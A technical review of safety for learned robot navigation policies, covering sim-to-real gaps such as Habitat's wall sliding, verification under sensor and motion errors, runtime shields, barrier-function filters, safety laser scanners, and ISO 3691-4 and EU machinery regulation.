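A policy can also learn to exploit an error in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues found this in Habitat, a widely used simulator for indoor navigation. When a command would have taken the simulated robot into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Policies learned to steer into walls and slide around corners. The physical robot, a LoCoBot with two driven wheels, had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

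The researchers scanned a laboratory, imported the scan into the Habitat simulator and ran nine policies in both the real laboratory and the simulated one. Each policy drove five routes in three room layouts, three times each, which gave 405 physical runs and took 40.5 hours. The researchers calculated the correlation between simulated and real results, where 1 means the results fall on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. They did this for success and for a path score that also rewards short routes.

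| Habitat setting | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, path score | Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

With sliding on, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The two settings differed only in sliding, so sliding explains the improvement in correlation. But the researchers tested only nine policies and used the same physical runs to pick the best of 22 settings, so the correlation could be lower in another building.

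Kadian and colleagues also tried adding to the simulation random motion errors based on measurements of the robot, but the simulation matched the real robot best without them. They suggest that the error model may not have reflected the actual conditions, so this result doesn't mean that the LoCoBot moves perfectly.

Sliding is still common in simulations. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published policies that follow written instructions. With sliding on, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of the successful runs included contact with an obstacle. Turning sliding off lowered the success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and the policy with the highest success rate fell from 67.5 to 31.4 percent. Only three of the papers they surveyed stated whether sliding was on. Some programs detect contact by checking whether the robot has stopped moving. This check missed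 at least 77 percent of the runs with contact, because a sliding robot keeps moving. All these tests were in simulation.

Simulation and the real robot still differ in other ways when sliding is turned off. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) compared three kinds of program that search for objects, with 60 physical runs of each across six homes. All three succeeded in about 80 percent of simulated runs. In the homes, the success rate of a single network that turned images directly into commands fell from 77 to 23 percent, while that of a system with separate learned parts rose from 81 to 90 percent. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), policies trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to find the place shown in a photo did about as well on a robot as in simulation. But the success rates of most policies trained from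 a few demonstrations, for other tasks, dropped to nearly zero on the robot.

Simulating the actual building seems to help. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani (2025) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between simulated and real results for scenes reconstructed from mobile device recordings. But even with a correlation of 1, the simulated collision rate could be wrong, because every policy could collide five times as often in reality as in simulation without changing the correlation.

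### Carrying a result to hardware

To find out whether a proof applies to a particular robot, a team can measure the model's errors and include them in the proof:

1. **Measure the errors on the robot.** Drive it on the floors where it will work, over the full range of speeds and turning rates, and record its true position with an external tracking system. Compare each movement with the model's prediction. Measure the delay, the position error, and the LiDAR's error on the surfaces in the building.
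2. **Add the errors to the model as disturbances.** After each command, enlarge the set of possible positions by the largest motion error. Widen each sensor reading by the largest sensor error, and include the delay in the reaction time.
3. **Repeat the check** with these disturbances and the exact network that runs on the robot.
4. **Replay counterexamples physically,** at first with foam obstacles. Start the robot in the state the verifier found, including its speed, and make several runs.
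5. **Compare predicted and observed failures.** Test some cases that the model predicts are safe as well, since replaying only the predicted failures cannot reveal the ones the model misses.

If the motion errors in step 1 are large, a better motion model may reduce them. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that policies for legged robots learned to rely on inaccuracies in detailed physics simulations, and that simple motion models built from real measurements worked better. Qian and colleagues also fit their model to how the target robot responds to commands. Their policy succeeded more often than the other learned policies they tested on 100 BARN courses, but the "target robot" in that test was a second simulator.

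In step 4, a counterexample that does not recur in a few physical runs may still be valid, because the verifier may have assumed the worst error at every moment, which rarely happens in so few runs.

Step 5 must include the cases predicted to be safe, because the robot can still fail in them. In Sohail and colleagues' study, the rover failed in 28 of the 59 cases that the simulator had predicted to be safe. The physical track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may account for some of these failures. When the prediction comes from a proof, one failure is enough to show that an assumption is false or the verifier has a bug, and the recorded data can show which measured error exceeded its limit.

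### When the disturbances break the proof

The example of the robot that slowed down in front of a wall shows how much error a proof can tolerate. The robot's speed is 0.5(d − 0.3), where d is its distance from the wall in metres. The certificate 0.25 − d proved that the robot stays at least 25 cm from the wall, more than the required 20 cm.

Let s be the largest error in the measured distance and w the largest error in the robot's movement per command. In the worst case the robot always measures s too much and always drives w too far. The next distance is then 0.9d + 0.03 − 0.1s − w, and the robot gradually approaches

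0.3 − s − 10w

The motion error counts ten times because the policy corrects only a tenth of a deviation with each command.

| Sensor error s | Motion error w | Closest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 2 mm | 26 cm | The old certificate still works |
| 3 cm | 4 mm | 23 cm | The old certificate fails, but 0.23 − d works |
| 3 cm | 8 mm | 19 cm | The requirement is false in the model |

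In the second row, the robot is still safe and the team only needs a new certificate. Similarly, if the disturbances make a reachability tool return "unknown", splitting the starting set may restore the proof.

No verifier can help in the third row. The team can change the policy's target stopping distance to 40 cm from the wall, which moves the closest distance to 29 cm. It can also check whether the disturbance is realistic, because a fixed error of 8 mm per command applies even when the robot is almost standing still and its wheels would hardly slip. If measurements show that the robot drives at most 10 percent further than commanded, the closest distance is 27 cm and the proof holds, even though the error at full speed is larger, at 1 cm.

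This approach does not work for glass. If a pane is 0.5 m from the robot and the wall behind it is 5 m from the robot, the sensor error is 4.5 m, and no useful proof holds under a disturbance that large. The team has to cover the glass, mark it on the robot's map, or add a sensor that detects it.

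## Protection while the robot drives, and what safety standards require

Most learned policies fail a verifier's check for at least some sensor readings, and retraining rarely removes every failure. Of the 780 policies that Amir and colleagues checked, only two passed all the queries. To use a policy that failed, a team can add a component that intervenes before a collision. This component can replace the policy's command, adjust it slightly, hand control to a second controller or cut the motor power.

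### A shield for the unverified regions

A shield checks each command before the wheels carry it out and replaces unsafe ones. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much computing time this adds in Particle World, a simple simulated task in which an agent steers past obstacles to a target. None of their five best policies collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. In a later measurement, the policies' collision rates were between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. A shield that was always on brought these rates to zero. It changed at most 11 percent of the commands but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

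The remedy is to find out in advance where the shield can stay off:

1. A program splits the input space into boxes and tests random points in each. If it finds no unsafe point, it marks the box as probably safe.
2. Marabou, the complete verifier from the TurtleBot study, checks every box marked as probably safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, so the shield is on slightly more often than necessary.
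4. An optional step rewrites the unsafe regions as a compact formula. Corsi and colleagues left it out of their measurements because it made the check slightly slower.
5. At every step of the drive, the robot's computer looks up whether the current input lies in an unsafe box. If it does, the shield checks the command. Otherwise the command goes straight to the wheels.

The second step took about two hours per policy. The table shows results for five policies per task. In mapless navigation, a robot finds its way using only its own sensors.

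| Task | Steps with the shield on | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, shield on in unsafe boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29 to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless navigation | 1 to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Three of the mapless policies needed the shield in less than 4 percent of steps, and the other two needed it in more than half. A team can therefore save a lot of computing time by measuring how often each policy needs the shield before choosing one.

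To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for mapless navigation. The guarantee for that task is only probabilistic, because a box marked as safe may contain an unsafe reading, and the shield is off in that box.

The shield also needs a model of how the robot moves, and a safe command must still exist when the shield activates. A TurtleBot nearly always has a safe command because it can turn on the spot. A fast robot can reach an inevitable collision state, where no command prevents a crash, so its safety property has to include the stopping distance.

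### Handing over to a second controller

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, ran a reachability tool during the drive. Their simulated TurtleBot3 makes a left turn between walls. Its network has two layers of 64 ReLUs, receives the robot's position and heading, and learned from 100 demonstration drives without obstacles. The researchers then put obstacles in its way, which the network cannot perceive. Every 0.2 s, the software runs this cycle:

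1. It estimates the robot's position from a map and the laser scan, and locates any obstacles.
2. POLAR-Express, a tool built on POLAR, computes all the states the robot could reach under the network in the next ten steps.
3. If none of these states touches an obstacle, the network drives.
4. Otherwise an avoidance controller takes over and circles the obstacle anticlockwise at a fixed distance. The network gets control back once its reachable set is clear.

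Looking further ahead triggers the hand-over earlier. It also enlarges the reachable set, so the set touches obstacles that the robot would not have hit.

| Steps computed ahead | Time under the avoidance controller | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 s | 78 s |
| 15 | 22 s | 80 s |
| 20 | 25 s | 82 s |
| 30 | 29 s | 89 s |

Computing 15 steps took 0.26 s, longer than the control cycle, so the result applied to a position the robot had already left. The TurtleBot travels 6 cm in that time at its top speed of 0.22 m/s, but a robot driving at 1.5 m/s would travel 39 cm. Computing 10 steps fit within the cycle on average, but a guarantee would require even the longest computation to fit. Even then, an obstacle that appears just after a check has begun can go unnoticed until the next check ends, up to 0.4 s later.

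Yang and colleagues assume that the avoidance controller is safe, and point out that it could take the robot to places from which the network cannot recover. The controller always steers around obstacles on the same side, so a shelf touching the wall on that side would block the robot. Braking in a straight line would be much easier to verify as a fallback, because the stopping-distance condition already covers it, but a robot that brakes in front of a fixed obstacle gets no further.

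### Changing the command as little as possible

A barrier-function filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. It uses a function h of the state that is positive where the robot is safe, the opposite sign from the certificates described earlier. If the policy proposes speed v_p and turning rate ω_p, the filter solves this problem in every cycle:

minimize ½(v − v_p)² + ½(ω − ω_p)²

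subject to h′ ≥ −kh, with v and ω within the robot's limits

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes, including the change that moving obstacles cause, and k is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. For the unicycle model, h′ is linear in v and ω, so a small computer can solve the problem hundreds of times a second.

Suppose a robot drives at 0.8 m/s straight towards a person who is walking towards it at 1 m/s. Let h be the gap between them, now 0.4 m, and let k be 4 per second. If v is the robot's speed, the gap shrinks at v + 1, so the constraint is v + 1 ≤ kh = 1.6. The filter lowers the speed from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s and does not change the turning rate. Once the gap is down to 0.2 m, the constraint becomes v ≤ −0.2, so a robot that cannot reverse has no permitted command.

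*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that the gap alone is a poor choice for h because it does not show whether the robot can still avoid the collision. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) therefore uses the smallest future gap that would occur if the robot avoided the pedestrian as well as it could and the pedestrian moved in the worst way the model allows. A solver computes this value for one robot and one pedestrian in about ten seconds, and a small network then learns how far the value lies below the current gap. This learned correction cannot be negative, so the filter never counts an actual overlap as safe, however badly the network has learned. With several pedestrians, the filter uses a smooth version of the lowest value.

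In simulation, the filter ran 250 times a second behind a planner that could not perceive obstacles. The robot crossed spaces with 5, 10 or 15 pedestrians who did not try to avoid it, in 100 random scenarios for each number. The filtered planner succeeded more often than four other planners at every crowd size, though its success rate fell as the crowd grew. Across these tests and similar ones with a drone, its success rate was up to 18 percent higher than that of the strongest alternative.

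On a physical delivery robot, h fell slightly below zero because of model errors and noisy measurements, but an extra buffer around obstacles prevented a collision. Derajić and colleagues state that their method does not by itself certify safety under such errors. The method also assumes that pedestrians keep their speed and turn by at most 20° a second, and abrupt turns are among the likely causes of the remaining failures.

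### Obstacles that change course

Many filters assume that every obstacle keeps its current velocity. Sah, Banday and Keshavan (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles*, tested such a filter in simulation with 15 obstacles that sped up, slowed down and turned smoothly, without aiming for the robot. h became negative in 54 percent of trials, and the robot collided in 10 percent. The filter gives no warning when this happens. In one run that ended in a collision, it satisfied its constraint in 92 percent of control cycles.

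Their improved filter reserves a margin for the worst manoeuvre an obstacle can make. This can work only if the robot can change its velocity faster than the obstacle can. An obstacle that moves at 1.2 m/s, accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s² and turns at up to 0.4 radians per second can change its velocity at up to 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.98 m/s². The simulated car-like robot can change its velocity at 1.4 m/s² or more, but only while it drives at 1 m/s or faster, because steering changes a car's velocity only when the car is moving.

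The guarantee therefore does not cover a robot that stops for people. The simulated robot in the CN-CBF study could not stop either, since its lowest speed was 0.25 m/s. A team that wants passive safety would have to adapt both methods.

With many obstacles, the strict version's constraints can conflict, leaving no permitted command. Sah and colleagues also tested softer versions, which treat the margin as a preference. These collided less often than the strict version but did not keep its guarantee. A soft version that estimated the obstacles' abilities from their recent motion collided in fewer than 7 percent of trials, compared with 43 percent for the ordinary filter.

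### A scanner that cuts the power

The last design ignores the network's command altogether. A safety-rated laser scanner is a separate, certified device that watches an area around the robot called the protective field:

1. The scanner sweeps its laser and measures the distance in each direction.
2. It compares each distance with the programmed edge of the field.
3. If something is inside the field, it switches off two output channels, the motors lose power and the brakes engage.
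4. When the field is clear again, power returns after a short delay.

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard for driverless warehouse vehicles, calls this a protective stop. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes a warehouse robot whose emergency stop uses spring-applied brakes, which engage even without electricity.

The field has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance. A robot that drives at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 1 m/s² travels 0.7 m before it stops. If a person approaches at 1.5 m/s, the robot needs a field of 2.5 m to stop before they meet.

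Manufacturers support the design mainly with reliability calculations. A scanner listed on DirectIndustry, an online equipment catalogue, has a protective field of up to 6.25 m and detects surfaces that reflect as little as 1.8 percent of the light. Its rate of dangerous failures, meaning faults that would prevent a necessary stop, is 0.09 per million hours. Omron gives a rate of 0.633 per million hours for the complete person-detection function of its LD robots, or one failure in about 180 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 of these robots running 16 hours a day would have three or four dangerous failures a year. A failure would hurt someone only if a person got in the robot's way before the fault was discovered.

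These figures do not cover a badly planned field, such as the gap between scanner areas that Huck and colleagues' search exploited.

### Robots that stop short of the goal

All four designs can keep a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a box stands between a TurtleBot and its goal. The network chooses "forward", and the shield replaces this with a left turn. The network then turns right to face the goal again, and the two steps repeat. A verifier that checked the network alone would miss this loop, because the left turn came from the shield, so any proof or test that the robot reaches its goal has to include the shield.

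A scanner keeps the robot stopped in front of a pallet until someone moves the pallet. A filter whose h is only the gap to the obstacle behaves similarly, slowing the robot in front of a wide box but never turning it. In a busy corridor, a robot that must wait 2 s for power after each stop, as Omron's LD robots do, may hardly move. ISO 3691-4 helps somewhat because it also allows a detection zone to trigger a change of path or speed instead of a stop.

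A team can train the policy with the shield switched on, so it learns to avoid situations where the shield intervenes. The team can also have the robot call a conventional route planner or a person when it has made no progress for, say, 30 seconds.

A filter that reads the same LiDAR as the policy is subject to the same sensor errors. In Ivanov and colleagues' tests, beams went missing near the hallway turn, and such a filter would also have registered open space there. A separate safety scanner protects against a crashed computer or a faulty policy, but its laser also passes through glass. A bumper that stops the robot on contact detects glass. However, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² travels another 4.5 cm after the brakes engage, so the bumper must compress by at least that much.

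### What an assessor asks for

ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. It sets requirements for braking, speed control, detection of people, emergency stops and the areas where the trucks operate. The second edition appeared in June 2023, and the Estonian standards body's entry, *ISO 3691-4:2023* (EVS, 2023), lists no later edition.

According to TÜV Rheinland (2021), the standard assigns each safety function a performance level based on the hazards it addresses. The levels are defined in ISO 13849-1 and run from a to e. Omron's manual gives level d as the requirement for detecting people. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The manual also specifies a category 3 design, in which a single fault must not disable the function, so such scanners have two output channels.

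The assessor therefore asks for a list of hazards, a reliability calculation for each safety function, and tests showing that the truck stops for a person in its path. A manufacturer can supply all of this without analysing the network.

Comparable evidence for a learned policy is not feasible to obtain today. The 300 collision-free runs support an upper limit of 1 percent per run, which equals 0.6 collisions per hour of driving if each run lasts a minute. Level d is about 600,000 times stricter. Demonstrating it through test drives alone would take around 3 million hours without a collision, or 340 years for one robot driving nonstop, and testing would have to start again after every retraining. Formal proofs take less time, but those for whole journeys only cover small networks and simple rooms. Certification today can rely on the stopping function because its parts are simple enough to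 analyse and stay the same when the network changes.

### Machine learning under EU machinery law

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to an official note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists this date as a correction of the original 14 January. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027.

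The regulation requires an independent assessment for six categories of machinery. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, two of these involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads the rule as covering behaviour that a system learned during training. A manufacturer might argue that the rule does not apply to a network with fixed weights, because the network does not evolve while the robot drives. Intertek's reading is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks having to repeat the assessment.

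Both readings cover only systems that ensure a safety function. There is a good case that a policy that only chooses the route, on a robot with a conventional safety scanner, falls outside these categories. The case is much weaker for a learned filter like CN-CBF, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. Adding machine learning to the protective device can therefore make certification harder.

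In July 2026, the EU amended these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

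The amendment also changed how the AI Act defines a safety component. The term covers parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as well as any part whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A navigation policy could fall under the second part of this definition. A bad command from the policy endangers people if nothing else keeps the robot off the road, but not if a scanner reliably stops the robot in time.

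### Robots on pavements

ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones or on public roads. For public zones it refers to ISO 13482:2014, which was written for personal care robots. A revision of that standard to cover service robots in general has been in preparation, so a manufacturer should confirm which edition is current before starting an assessment.

Stopping the robot protects people less well in a public zone, which is open to people with no training or awareness of the robot. A cyclist at 6 m/s crosses a 6.25 m protective field in about a second and may ride into a robot that has already stopped. On a pedestrian crossing, a stopped robot is an obstacle in the road. In the Tallinn accident, stopping the robot once it was on the crossing would not have prevented the injuries.

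RCC Safety's *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR* (2019) notes that the standard for person-detecting equipment describes typical indoor industrial use. Certification under this standard does not show that a scanner works in heavy rain or snow. A scanner that scans horizontally also does not detect the edge of a kerb.

A pavement robot therefore depends on decisions that a stopping function cannot make, such as when to cross and where to wait. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot repeatedly struck a woman, and on a New Jersey cyclist's plan to sue over another alleged collision. Neither allegation shows which part of the robot was at fault.

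### A model safety argument

The table gives a short safety argument for a warehouse robot that drives at up to 1 m/s and has the 2.5 m protective field calculated above.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is at rest before a person walking at up to 1.5 m/s touches it | Stopping tests with a full load at top speed | The floor is no more slippery than in the tests, and nobody runs or steps out from behind a shelf inside the field |
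| The stopping function has less than one dangerous failure per million hours | Reliability calculation for the scanner, relays and brakes | Technicians inspect and replace the parts on schedule |
| No command from the network can delay a stop | Wiring diagrams, and tests with the network's output fixed at full speed | Nobody bypasses the scanner |
| The scanner can detect every obstacle on the route | Survey of the building, with markings on glass and barriers around tables | Staff repeat the survey whenever the layout changes |
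| The network never drives forward when the front beam is shorter than the stopping distance | Proof for the exact network on the robot, repeated with a second verifier | The LiDAR error stays within the measured limit |
| The robot reaches its goal without help on at least 99 percent of trips | 300 successful random trips with all protective devices switched on | The trips resemble the robot's daily work |

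If the first four claims hold, people are protected even if the network fails completely. The proof about the front beam reduces the number of emergency stops, and the test trips show that the robot is useful. After retraining the network, the team has to renew only the evidence for the last two claims. If it moves the robot to a pavement, it has to start again from the first claim, because cyclists can ride faster than 1.5 m/s.
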